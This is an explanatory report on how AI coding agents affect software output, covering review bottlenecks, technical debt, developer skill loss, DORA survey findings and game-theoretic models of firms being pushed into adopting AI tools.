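Commits rose by 109% among GitHub developers who adopted synchronous agents but by only 20% at companies that adopted agents. Much of this gap comes from how each study defines adoption. Demirer and colleagues measured people who had started using an agent themselves. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms from the date of adoption, including engineers who never used the agent, and they give this as the likely reason for their lower figures. If a third of a firm's engineers used agents and each made 62% more commits, like the most active quarter on GitHub, the firm's total would rise by about 21%. The one-third share is hypothetical, but the example shows that the two results need not conflict.

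Many public repositories belong to one person, who can merge a change without asking anybody, whereas company engineers work on shared systems, spend part of the week in meetings and usually need a colleague's approval. GitHub adopters also chose the tool themselves, while many company engineers got it because their employer bought it.

The different comparison groups probably also explain part of the gap between the results. Some engineers at firms that had not yet adopted AI will have used it privately, which makes Chen and Stratton's measured effect too small. Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem because their comparison group comes from the previous year.

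*AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026), Suproteem Sarkar's study of the agent built into the code editor Cursor, is one of two papers that Demirer and colleagues cite for productivity gains of 35% to 40% from agents. Those gains are close to the rise in pull requests in Chen and Stratton's November revision. Chen and Stratton cite Sarkar's study as evidence on coding productivity, which is an early stage in producing software, so it doesn't settle how much more software customers received. A later paper by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi found that people sent Cursor's agent 44% more messages a week after new models came out in late 2025, mostly for complex tasks. Better models evidently led people to use the agent more, but that doesn't show they finished more software, since a developer may send more messages because the agent keeps getting something wrong.

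The two large studies agree much more closely on how much of the coding gain becomes finished work than on the size of the gain itself. On GitHub, synchronous agents raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, so releases rose a little under a third as much as pull requests. In the November revision, agents raised pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, a ratio of a little under two fifths. Both ratios are rough. Subtracting the Docker results from the GitHub figures would cut the GitHub ratio to under a fifth, and the company figure from the November revision depends on a borderline estimate. The two measures of finished work also differ, since one release can contain dozens of resolved issues. Still, a manager who sees a 30% rise in pull requests has good reason to expect finished work to rise by about 10%.

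### Whether the bottleneck will last

Optimists reply that review is slow only because firms sped up coding first, and that firms will now speed up the rest of the process. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that the researchers themselves expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks.

Adopting AI review tools, the most obvious remedy, has not been enough so far. In Chen and Stratton's November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted them, yet people still did most of the reviewing and approval still took much longer than before. A firm that relied heavily on AI review might do better than the average.

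Some firms seem willing to let AI agents review their own code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering managers. In it, 47% said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in review being named as the bottleneck. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, argues that managers used to choose carefully what to build because engineers' time was expensive, and that review is now "the only gate left". If he is right, some of the reviewers' extra work is deciding whether a change should exist at all, which is harder to automate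 than looking for errors.

Firms can also move people from coding to reviewing, and they seem to have done so already. Chen and Stratton estimate that after firms adopted agents, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. For a developer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 5 reviewing, that would mean about 15 and a half hours of coding and 7 of review. Review labour has roughly kept pace with the 44% rise in lines of code, yet approval times still went up.

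Review may be a bottleneck because it usually falls to people who already know the code, which Woodruff reports was true in 82.8% of cases. A company can hire more engineers, but newcomers need months to learn why the code is written as it is, and the colleagues who already know can review only so much in a day. Woodruff concludes that firms can't solve the problem simply by hiring. They could still reduce the amount of code to review by asking developers to submit smaller changes and check the agent's work before passing it on. That would mean giving up some of the extra code, which is a small loss if most of it was never going to ship.

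Better models are the most promising of the three remedies, and some evidence supports them. In the weak-link model, a tool that helps at a later stage raises final output more than an equally powerful one that helps only with typing, because its gains have fewer stages left to pass through. Tools have been moving toward those later stages. Among GitHub developers, releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and 20% with synchronous agents. Among companies, assistants had almost no effect on resolved issues, while the latest estimate for agents is a 13.7% increase. Better models could also reduce the review load by writing code that needs fewer corrections. But review times kept rising through August 2026, when models were much better than a year earlier, so up to then any improvement in the code had not made up for the growth in its quantity.

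Chen and Stratton simulated how the pace of review affects software output. If review keeps improving at its present pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year over five years, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year. These are scenarios from a model, and the higher one assumes that review can keep up with coding, which is disputed.

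Woodruff worries about how firms will respond to a number like 341.4%. A company can shorten approval times by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or by letting one model approve another's work without anyone reading it. Both lower the approval time on a manager's dashboard, and the difference may take months to show in the software.

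## Defects, maintenance and skills

A team that merges code without checking it carefully looks faster at first, but the problems may only appear months later, when somebody has to change that code. Programmers call these deferred problems *technical debt*. They can include code that is harder to change, extra checking for senior staff, or developers who no longer understand what they ship.

Suppose the invoicing company's developers start using an agent on 1 January 2026. They have 2,400 working hours a quarter, and a change takes them 40 hours by hand or 32 with the agent. But they don't tidy the agent's code, and each quarter's untidy code adds seven hours to every later change because developers first have to work out what it does.

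| 2026 | Hours per change | Changes finished | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 32 | 75 | 60 |
| April to June | 39 | 62 | 60 |
| July to September | 46 | 52 | 60 |
| October to December | 53 | 45 | 60 |
| Whole year | | 234 | 240 |

In April the manager can truthfully report a 25% gain, but over the year the team finishes six fewer changes than it would have without the agent. Giving up the agent in October wouldn't help, because the untidy code would remain and a change by hand would now take 61 hours. If the untidy code had added four hours a quarter instead of seven, the team would have finished about 256 changes, 7% more than without the agent. The first quarter looks the same in both cases, so a short study can't distinguish them.

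### Speed and complexity after adopting Cursor

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) matched 806 open-source GitHub projects that had added settings files for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They tracked both groups until August 2025, and each month they ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults and scores how hard it is to follow.

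In the first month after adoption, projects made 55% more commits than the comparison group and added three to five times as many lines. The gain in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither gain was statistically significant. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by an average of 29% and commits by a statistically insignificant 3%. SonarQube's warnings rose by 30% and its code complexity score by 42%, and both stayed high.

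This looks like the invoicing team's year, but technical debt probably explains only part of why the speed gain faded. He and colleagues estimated how a project's complexity in one month affects the lines it adds in the next. Their estimate implies that a 42% rise in complexity cuts later output by about 22%. In the same model, adopting Cursor multiplies the lines added by about 2.8, so complexity would have to reach roughly four times its original level to cancel the gain.

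The researchers think it more likely that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, ran into its limits and used it less. In months when developers were editing Cursor's settings files, their projects still produced code faster. If that explanation is right, the complicated code remained in the projects after the speed gains ended.

Warnings rose largely because the projects had more code, so Cursor may not have made a typical line any more faulty. But projects with Cursor were 9% more complex even after controlling for their size and activity.

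This study covered early tools, and half the projects had three contributors or fewer. The settings files show only that somebody set Cursor up, not how much anyone used it. Demirer and colleagues, who followed individuals rather than projects, found that the gains from agents adopted in 2025 did not fade over 30 weeks, so the temporary speedup in this study may be limited to early versions or to projects whose developers lost interest. However, they didn't measure complexity, and nobody has shown that later tools avoid increasing it.

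### Whether other people can change the code

A complexity score matters only if complex code takes longer to change. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving developers someone else's code to change. The experiment, run in late 2024, had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Those who liked working with AI used it, and the others worked without it. In the second phase, other developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature by hand. Forty of them worked on code written with AI, and 35 on code written without it.

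Newcomers took a median of 136 minutes on the AI-assisted code and 173 on the rest. The difference could easily be chance, since its 95% interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either. It averaged 8.49 and 8.44 on CodeHealth, a maintainability score from 1 to 10 sold by CodeScene, where Borg works. A second analysis found a small advantage, about 0.1 points, for code written by habitual AI users.

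The experiment is good evidence against a large penalty for AI-assisted code, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. A delay of 38 minutes would be 22% of the control group's time, and the invoicing team's code slowed later changes by about that much after one quarter. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase finished, and those who found the code hardest may have given up. The developers who wrote the code had also chosen whether to use AI, so the two sets of code came from different kinds of people.

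Adding a single feature is also a mild test, because debt is supposed to build up over many changes. A possible sign of this buildup was that an already complicated method (a named block of code that does one job) became more complicated in 55% of the solutions that built on AI-assisted code, against 31% of the others. The control group more often had a different fault, long lists of simple values passed from one method to another, which appeared in 26% of its solutions and 8% of the AI-assisted ones. The overall scores were about equal.

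Borg and colleagues also describe a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, in which about 100 participants solved algorithmic problems in Python. With Copilot they were 42.3% faster, and their code had fewer bugs. The exercises were short, and nobody had to maintain the code.

All of this evidence predates agents that write whole features. Current agents might produce worse code because they write more of it, or better code because the models have improved. They may also make the later changes themselves, and it is unknown whether complicated code slows an agent as much as it slows a person. The newcomers in Borg and colleagues' second phase had no AI help.

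### Who does the extra checking

Even when code is easy to change, somebody has to check that it is correct before it merges. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* that this work falls on a project's most experienced people. They used the limited preview of Copilot that GitHub launched in June 2021, which officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. They compared Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with projects in languages such as C and Java, from July 2020 to July 2022.

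Across 2,755 projects, those in supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than the others. For a given number of pull requests, contributors also had to add 2.4% more follow-up commits before the work was acceptable. Xu and colleagues read this as a sign of technical debt, though reviewers caught these problems and had contributors fix them right away.

They then divided 1,699 contributors into quarters by how much each had committed before the preview. The most active quarter, whom they call core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. They conclude from this that review displaced the core contributors' own coding.

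The sizes of the changes don't fit that conclusion well. Before the preview, the average core contributor made 976 commits a year and reviewed 166 pull requests. The changes therefore come to about 11 extra reviews and about 185 fewer commits, and 11 reviews can hardly take as long as 185 commits. Core contributors may also have done other maintenance work that the study didn't count. The fall may also be partly a statistical artefact, because people chosen for being unusually active in one year tend to be less active in the next, and the least active tend to do more, whatever tools they have. Comparing them with equally active people in unsupported languages would remove this effect, but the paper's equations don't make clear whether it did so.

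The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot, so they inferred it from the programming language. They cite a 2025 study by Hoffmann and colleagues that found almost the reverse: developers with access to Copilot shifted towards coding and away from managing projects. The rise in rework is the more solid result, but it is small. It was also measured with early autocomplete, which produced far less code for others to check than an agent does.

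Later evidence about senior staff comes from weaker study designs but covers tools closer to those now in use. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ. This is consistent with the longer approval times that Chen and Stratton measured at firms using agents. Xu and colleagues mention a more extreme case from January 2026, when cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports were overwhelming its reviewers. The reports took almost no effort to send, but the project had to investigate each one.

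### What developers learn

The colleague can review the date fix because he once learned how the program handles dates. If AI helps the next generation of developers finish such tasks without learning that, the company will have fewer people able to check its code. A developer who loses the skill may also find it harder to stop using the tool.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial for Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 developers programming tasks that required a library (a package of ready-made code) they had not used before, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. All the developers then took a quiz on the library without AI.

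The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, which Anthropic compares to a difference of nearly two letter grades. The gap is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the control group's score, though some accounts call it a 17% reduction. It was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skills needed to supervise AI-written code. The group with AI finished in about 23 minutes and the other in about 25, a difference that could be chance, so on average people using AI learned less without saving a measurable amount of time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the lowest scores came from people who had handed the work over to the AI. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who delegated may be people who would have learned less anyway.

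The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show how much either group would have known a month later. It also doesn't show whether lower scores lead to worse software. One critic, quoted by InfoQ (2026), objected that the trial measured how people learn something new to them, not how AI affects programmers in general. That is a fair limit, and it makes the result most relevant to junior staff and anyone joining an unfamiliar project. The same article cites earlier Anthropic research in which AI cut task time by 80% when developers already had the skills, and a study of students that concluded that using AI might not hinder their performance and could even help it.

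Other trials suggest that the outcome depends on what the AI does for the learner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a GPT-4 tutor raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. Adding prompts and guardrails to the same model largely removed the loss. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic conversation themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation on most measures, a very large effect. Neither trial involved programming, but both imply that the company could get different results from the same model by having it question a junior developer instead of giving her the finished fix.

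Studies of experienced programmers working on real code are fewer and smaller. In *ChatGPT*, a laboratory study, Anderson (2026) watched ten advanced student developers extend a sizeable program they didn't know, five of them with AI. Those five repeatedly handed parts of the work to the AI, yet both groups showed the same kinds of problem-solving behaviour. Groups of five were too small to establish how often people engage in each behaviour. AI sometimes helped people who were stuck and sometimes kept them stuck for longer.

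Studies of newer tools mostly point towards a loss of understanding. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a November study of professional practice, links incomplete checking of AI code to developers losing their understanding and sense of ownership of it. Seniority did not reliably prevent this, but shared team conventions helped, presumably because developers who know how their team lays out such code can follow code that nobody on the team wrote. It isn't certain that incomplete checking causes the loss, since developers who don't understand the code may also find it harder to check.

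### DORA's surveys of speed and stability

The most widely quoted figures on whether AI makes software less reliable come from DORA, the Google team that ran the 2025 survey of AI use among technology professionals. DORA asks people how quickly and how often their teams deliver changes, which it calls *throughput*, and how often those changes fail or need urgent repair, which it calls *instability*.

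| Edition | More AI use went with | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Lower throughput | Higher |
| 2025 | Higher throughput | Higher |

In the 2024 edition, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. The marketing page *AI Impact Brief* repeats these figures. Respondents who used AI more also rated their documentation 7.5% better and their code 3.4% better. The report's suggested explanation for the lower stability is that AI led people to put more code into each change, and large changes are riskier to release.

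RedMonk (2025) compared the two editions and found that, a year later, greater AI use was associated with higher rather than lower throughput and with more time spent on valuable work. It was still associated with instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

These are associations between survey answers. The 7.2% figure means that people who reported more AI use tended to report less stable releases, and it doesn't predict what would happen to a team that adopted AI. A struggling team may turn to AI for help, and a well-run team may both adopt early and deliver quickly for other reasons. The surveys don't follow the same teams from year to year, so the change of sign could reflect better tools, more practice, or a different mix of respondents. For the same reason, the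 surveys can't show whether AI use slows a team down later.

Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, interpret the results as showing that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so strong teams improve and struggling ones get worse. That would explain why averages vary so much between editions, but a survey taken at one point in time can't establish it.

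There does not appear to be a 2026 edition of the survey. In July, the latest publication listed on DORA's home page was a report on the return on investment from AI-assisted development, and Harvey (2026) still presented the 2025 findings in a conference talk, *AI is an Amplifier*. The report by DORA (2026) provides a method for calculating returns but relies on the 2025 data for its account of instability. InfoQ (2026) notes that DORA asks readers to treat the report's calculations as "a high-uncertainty estimate".

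DORA also expects most organisations to go through a *J-curve*, in which productivity dips after adoption and rises later. The invoicing team's year went in the opposite order. If DORA is right, a manager has reason to persist after a poor first quarter, but if the slowdown comes later, a manager has reason to wait before calling a good first quarter a success. The projects that He and colleagues studied sped up first and then slowed, which counts against the J-curve for small open-source projects, but large companies have more procedures to change and may well start with a dip.

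### Defect counts from companies

Companies that sell tools to developers publish many figures on failures and faults, but these are weak evidence because they cover only the seller's own customers, usually lack a comparison group, and often come from a firm whose product is supposed to fix the problem. *AI in engineering* (2026), from DX, which sells measurements of engineering work, raises concerns about larger pull requests, falling confidence in changes and rising failure rates. According to Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026), JetBrains' 2026 report describes pressure on reviews and worries about reliability.

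CircleCI, a vendor whose service runs the automatic builds and tests that check each change to a program, has reported good news that deserves the same caution. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), analysed more than 22 million of these runs from August 2026. Early in the year, AI-written changes had often been too large and had broken builds, and the success rate on customers' main code had been at a five-year low. By August that rate had recovered and developers were fixing broken code sooner, though most teams were not delivering any faster. The recovery is some evidence against the idea that unreliable code is piling up. But passing the tests shows only that the code does what somebody thought to test, and a program that is hard to follow can pass all of them.

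The number of defects can also rise when the quality of the code hasn't changed. If one change in fifty causes a failure, a company that merges 1,000 changes a month has 20 failures, and one that merges 2,000 has 40. Spotify faced something like this when its monthly merged changes more than doubled, and it reviewed its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo faulty releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). A company in that position has to make each change safer to keep its service as reliable as before, and the cost of doing so should be counted against the value of the extra code.

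## How competition can push every firm to adopt

Buying an AI coding tool may be a manager's best choice even if she knows that little of the extra code reaches customers and that somebody has to check and maintain all of it, because her profits also depend on what her competitors do. In economics, a *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best whatever the others do. In an *adoption trap*, buying the tool is the dominant strategy for every firm, yet all of them would earn more if none bought it. Firms can fall into this trap even if they know exactly what the tool does.

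### A trap that helps customers

Suppose two firms sell near-identical invoicing programs. If they serve Q thousand customers between them, each customer pays €(100 − Q) a year. Serving a customer costs €40 a year, or €34 with an AI tool that costs each firm €100,000 a year. Profits below are in thousands of euros.

Each firm decides how many customers to take on, given the number its rival takes on, an assumption known as Cournot competition. If firm 1 has unit cost c₁ and serves q₁ thousand customers while its rival serves q₂ thousand, it earns q₁ × (100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁) before paying for the tool. This is highest when q₁ = (100 − c₁ − q₂)/2. The rival follows the same rule, and solving the two equations together gives

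q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3

Firm 1's margin per customer then also equals q₁, so it earns q₁² before paying for the tool. If neither firm adopts, each serves 20 thousand customers and earns 400. If only firm 1 adopts, it serves 24 thousand and earns 24² − 100 = 476, while its rival drops to 18 thousand and earns 324. If both adopt, each serves 22 thousand and earns 22² − 100 = 384.

| | Neither adopts | One adopts | Both adopt |
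|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Profit with the tool | | 476 | 384 |
| Profit without the tool | 400 | 324 | |
| Customers' gain | | 82 | 168 |
| Gain to firms and customers together | | 82 | 136 |

If its rival has not adopted, a firm earns 476 by adopting and 400 by not adopting. If its rival has adopted, the firm earns 384 by adopting and 324 by not adopting. Both firms therefore adopt, and each earns 16 less than if neither had.

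The tool saves €6 per customer, but competition pushes the price down by €4, so the firms keep only €2. The 40 thousand existing customers save €160 thousand in total and the 4 thousand new ones gain about €8 thousand, so customers gain about €168 thousand. The firms lose €32 thousand between them. Firms and customers together gain about €136 thousand, but all of the benefit goes to the customers.

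The firms could avoid this by agreeing not to buy the tool, but customers would then lose €168,000 a year. Such an agreement would work much like a cartel's promise to limit output.

The tool's price determines whether the firms are trapped. When both firms have the tool, it adds 84 to each one's profit before its cost. It is worth 160 to a firm whose rival already has it, because that firm would otherwise lose customers. At any price between 84 and 160, both firms buy the tool and earn less than they would if it did not exist. A seller without competitors could charge nearly 160, leaving each firm with a profit of about 324, the same as if only its rival had the tool.

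More competitors can make the trap worse. With four such firms, each earns 144 if none adopts. Each firm still earns more by adopting, whatever the others do, but once all four have the tool, each earns only 74. Customers gain 242 and the firms lose 279, mostly because each firm pays full price for the tool but serves fewer customers with it than it would with fewer competitors. Together, firms and customers lose 37, though the tool's seller receives 400. The loss would be smaller if small firms paid less for the tool.

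In the two-firm game, the first firm to adopt gains 76 and its rival loses 76. This *business stealing*, on its own, gives firms too much reason to adopt. Customers also gain, but the adopter can't collect that gain, which on its own gives firms too little reason to adopt. In this game the two effects nearly cancel out. The first adopter gains 76 when everyone together gains 82, and the second gains 60 when everyone together gains 54.

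*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the same two effects in the market for AI models. Under one assumption about pricing, business stealing was about three quarters as large as the benefit software developers got from better models without paying for it. AI companies therefore had too little reason to improve their models, holding their rivals' strategies fixed. This result is about companies that make AI, not those that buy coding tools, but it shows that business stealing doesn't always lead to overinvestment.

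Economists have studied a similar game in which firms spend on research to cut their costs. Burr, Knauff and Stepanova, in *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers*, found that two Cournot competitors both invest, and both earn less than if neither had, when research is fairly cheap and little of one firm's spending helps the other. In their model, this outcome always benefits consumers and society. The four-firm example suggests this conclusion may not carry over to a tool that every firm has to buy separately.

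### A market that does not grow

Customers gain nothing if the tool only affects which firm they buy from. Suppose two firms equally split a market worth 100 a year, and a tool costing 6 helps a firm produce more impressive sales demonstrations. If only one firm buys it, that firm takes 60 of the market and keeps 54 after paying for the tool, while its rival gets 40. If both buy it, they split the market equally again and each keeps 44, down from 50 without it.

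Each firm again does better by adopting, whatever the other does, since 54 is more than 50 and 44 is more than 40. But this time the two firms lose 12 between them, customers gain nothing, and only the tool's seller benefits. If the seller spends little on providing the tool, most of the 12 is a transfer from one set of owners to another. If providing it uses up computing power and engineers' time, those resources produce nothing for anyone else.

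Most software probably falls between these two cases. A date fix is useful to the customer who needed it, but a feature that one company copies from another's product may help win a sale and then go unused.

The published model closest to the fixed market is about investment firms. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), firms adopt AI to beat the market, but their extra returns shrink as more of them adopt it, until the adopters' combined net gain is zero. They keep spending more on AI because any firm that stops upgrading falls behind. The paper calls this a *Red Queen equilibrium*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The assumption of a fixed total suits trading better than software, since one trader beats the market largely at other traders' expense.

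Economists made the same argument about computers long before AI coding tools existed. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) asked why researchers could not find the productivity gains that firms expected from their spending on computers. One of its four possible explanations was redistribution, meaning that "IT rearranges the shares of the pie without making it any bigger." For example, a firm might use computers for marketing, which can win customers without adding to total output. It might also use them to learn about demand or prices before its rivals, which can be very profitable for the firm without creating new wealth.

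Brynjolfsson compared this to advertising and pointed out that redistribution can't explain low returns at individual firms. If computers only moved profits around, firms that spent little on them would lose market share and profits to those that spent more. He also noted that firms first bought computers mainly to cut administrative costs, and many still justified them that way. He thought errors in measuring output, such as not counting the convenience of cash machines, probably explained most of the paradox.

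### When automation costs firms their customers

In the games so far, firms lose money because they pay for the tool and then compete away what it saves. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a trap with a different cause. Each firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the wage savings, but the workers it lays off spend less, and every firm in the market shares the lost sales.

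The model has N identical firms, each choosing what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also removes ℓ of spending from the market, which is the wage multiplied by the share of it that the worker doesn't recover through a new job or benefits, and by the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. The cost of fitting AI into each further task rises at a rate k.

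Each firm loses only ℓ/N of the missing spending, so it automates until the saving no longer covers this loss and the cost of fitting in the AI. If all firms decided together, they would count the whole of ℓ. The two rates are

- each firm deciding alone: (s − ℓ/N)/k
- all firms deciding together: (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between them is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, so it grows with the number of firms. A monopolist automates the right amount because it bears the whole loss. No firm automates until the number of firms exceeds ℓ/s.

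Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% of a wage, workers recover 30% of lost income, and they spend half of their income on the industry's products. If the wage is 1, then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. With k equal to 1, all firms deciding together would automate 35% of tasks, raising each firm's profit by 6.1% of its original wage bill. Firms deciding separately would do the following.

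| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Rise in each firm's profit, as share of original wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

Even with very many firms, then, owners are no worse off than before AI. They only miss the gain they would have made if all firms had automated less, while workers lose income. The outcome is worse if AI is easy to fit into every task and each automated task reduces spending on the industry's products by more than it saves the firm. Every firm then automates everything, and all earn less than if none had automated. Suppose workers spend all their income on the industry's products, recover none of their lost pay, and AI costs 30% of the wage it replaces. Each firm's profit then falls by 30% of its old wage bill.

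Better AI widens the gap between the share of tasks each firm automates and the share that would be best for the firms jointly. If AI also produces more per task than a person, each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by automating more than they do. When they all do this, the gains in market share cancel out, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call a Red Queen effect. With seven firms, the same costs and enough outside demand, a 20% advantage in output per task would raise the share each firm automates from 65% to about 89%, while the best joint share would stay at 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that this doesn't mean better AI makes society poorer, because their measure leaves out what consumers gain when output rises and prices fall.

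They also conclude that voluntary agreements would not solve the problem. If five of the seven firms agreed to act together and kept their word, they would still automate 45% of tasks, and each would gain by breaking the agreement. A tax on each automated task equal to 30% of a wage would cut the rate to 35%.

The model fits poorly when applied to the software industry alone, because programmers spend only a tiny part of their income on software. If that share were 1% instead of 50%, the largest possible gap would shrink from 35 percentage points to less than one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that lost wages reduce spending in every industry, so a model of one industry understates the total damage. This is reasonable, but a firm deciding whether to buy coding tools would then be responding to an economy-wide problem to which it contributes almost nothing.

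The mechanism also requires firms to lay off many workers who then don't find equally good jobs. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little. Chen and Stratton found no detectable fall in employment at firms that adopted coding agents. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say displacement has not yet reached the scale at which their effect would show in firms' profits.

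### What firms do with the time they save

Firms can also compete away a productivity gain after adopting the tool. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) models firms that have all become more productive and must choose between producing the same output in fewer hours and producing more in the same hours. In the model, total market revenue is fixed, each firm's share of it equals its share of output, and workers' pay stays the same.

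Suppose ten equal firms share revenue of 100 and together spend 20 on costs that depend on hours worked, such as energy and equipment. Productivity rises by 50%. Before wages and other fixed costs, one firm earns the following.

| | The other nine cut hours | The other nine expand output |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts hours | 8.67 | 5.56 |
| It expands output | 12.29 | 8.00 |

Each firm earns more by expanding output, whatever the others do, so they all expand and earn 8.00 each. If they had all held back, each would have earned 8.67, and their employees could have worked a third fewer hours for the same pay. Dasdan gives a computer-checked proof that everyone expanding is the only stable outcome if each firm would lose more revenue by holding back alone than it would save in hourly costs.

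With these numbers, ten firms that compete for years could keep to shorter hours by threatening to expand permanently if anyone cheats. The threat works if they always notice cheating and value the next period's profit at least 84% as much as the present one's. If they noticed only one case in ten, the minimum would rise to about 98%. Dasdan considers working hours hard to monitor, since firms can hide overtime and employees can work from home in the evening.

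Because revenue is fixed in Dasdan's model, extra output only lowers the price, and Dasdan leaves out what buyers gain from that. In the invoicing game, the customers' gain was larger than the firms' loss. Dasdan's result therefore explains how competition could keep AI from shortening developers' hours, but it can't show that society would be better off if their hours were shorter.

### When the tool does not help

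All these traps assume that the tool works. Suppose instead that managers wrongly believe it does. In the invoicing game, a firm that buys a useless tool for 100 still has unit costs of 40 and earns 300, while a firm that doesn't buy it earns 400 whatever its rival does. Brynjolfsson explained this kind of case separately, as mismanagement. Managers who can't measure what computers do for their firm may rely on rules of thumb and buy them anyway.

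A firm that abstains loses customers if adoption is a trap, but earns more than its rivals if adoption is a mistake. Competition should therefore discourage mistaken adoption, as abstainers grow and adopters notice that they have fallen behind.

That correction can take a very long time if profits are noisy. Suppose a company's annual profit typically varies by €1 million for reasons unrelated to the tool, and the tool wastes €100,000 a year. The difference in profit between one adopter and one abstainer would typically vary by €1.4 million. Someone would have to compare about 800 such pairs of firms to clearly distinguish the waste from chance. Asking the developers wouldn't settle it either, since they often misjudge their own speed.

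Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained why learning from experience can fail in a changing market. Trial and error works only if a firm can compare the result of a trial with what another choice would have brought. It can't make that comparison when the market changes during the trial.

Alchian also argued that markets select firms by how they do relative to their actual competitors. A firm survives if it makes a profit, even if it could have made much more. If both invoicing companies waste 100, each earns 300 and both stay in business. Selection can only favor practices that some firm has tried, so if every firm uses the tool, none can learn from a competitor without it what they are losing. A new firm could enter without the tool, but its founders may hold the same belief as everyone else.

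Firms that can't tell what works tend to copy successful competitors, according to Alchian. This is often sensible, but it can spread a useless tool if a company that was already doing well happens to buy it. Copying also protects managers, because following accepted practice gives them an excuse if a choice turns out badly. Alchian calls the error "inexcusable" when a manager has made her own choice. Managers therefore have a reason to buy a tool they doubt if everyone else is buying it. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* includes a similar motive, since its Red Queen equilibrium exists only when managers care enough about their own careers.

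Investors and employees may also reward adoption directly. According to *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), some firms claim AI capabilities they don't have because investors and business partners expect them to show that they use AI. If appearing to use AI cut the invoicing company's cost of raising money by more than 100 a year, buying a useless tool would be profitable. But a false claim would cost even less, so this pressure may produce more announcements than real use.

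Employees' preferences are a stronger reason to buy the tool itself. Some developers refused to join METR's late-2025 experiment because they didn't want to work without AI, and a company that banned the tools might struggle to hire such developers. Paying for a tool could then make sense even if it didn't speed up the work, just as companies pay for pleasant offices.

Caution also has advantages. In a later reading of Alchian, the legal scholars Manne and Zywicki suggest that apparent defects of profitable firms, such as conservatism and bureaucracy, may help them by limiting the effects of people's biases. A slow purchasing department could keep a company from following a fad, but it would also delay a tool that works.

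### Why nobody checks a popular tool

The workers best placed to discover that a tool is flawed may have no reason to test it. Tenev (2025), in *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption*, models a manager whose workers have gained access to a new technology. A good technology raises a worker's output above the usual level of 1, and a bad one reduces it to zero. Each worker can test the technology first, which takes effort and gives a mostly reliable answer. The manager can't see who tested it, but she sees who uses it and, later, whose work fails. Before she knows the results, she pays workers more if they use it.

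Suppose there is a 90% chance that the technology is good, that a good one raises output by 20%, and that a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Under Tenev's formula, testing is then worth 7.2% of a worker's normal output. If testing costs 5% of that output, everyone should test. Testing would also cut each worker's chance of failure from 10% to 1%.

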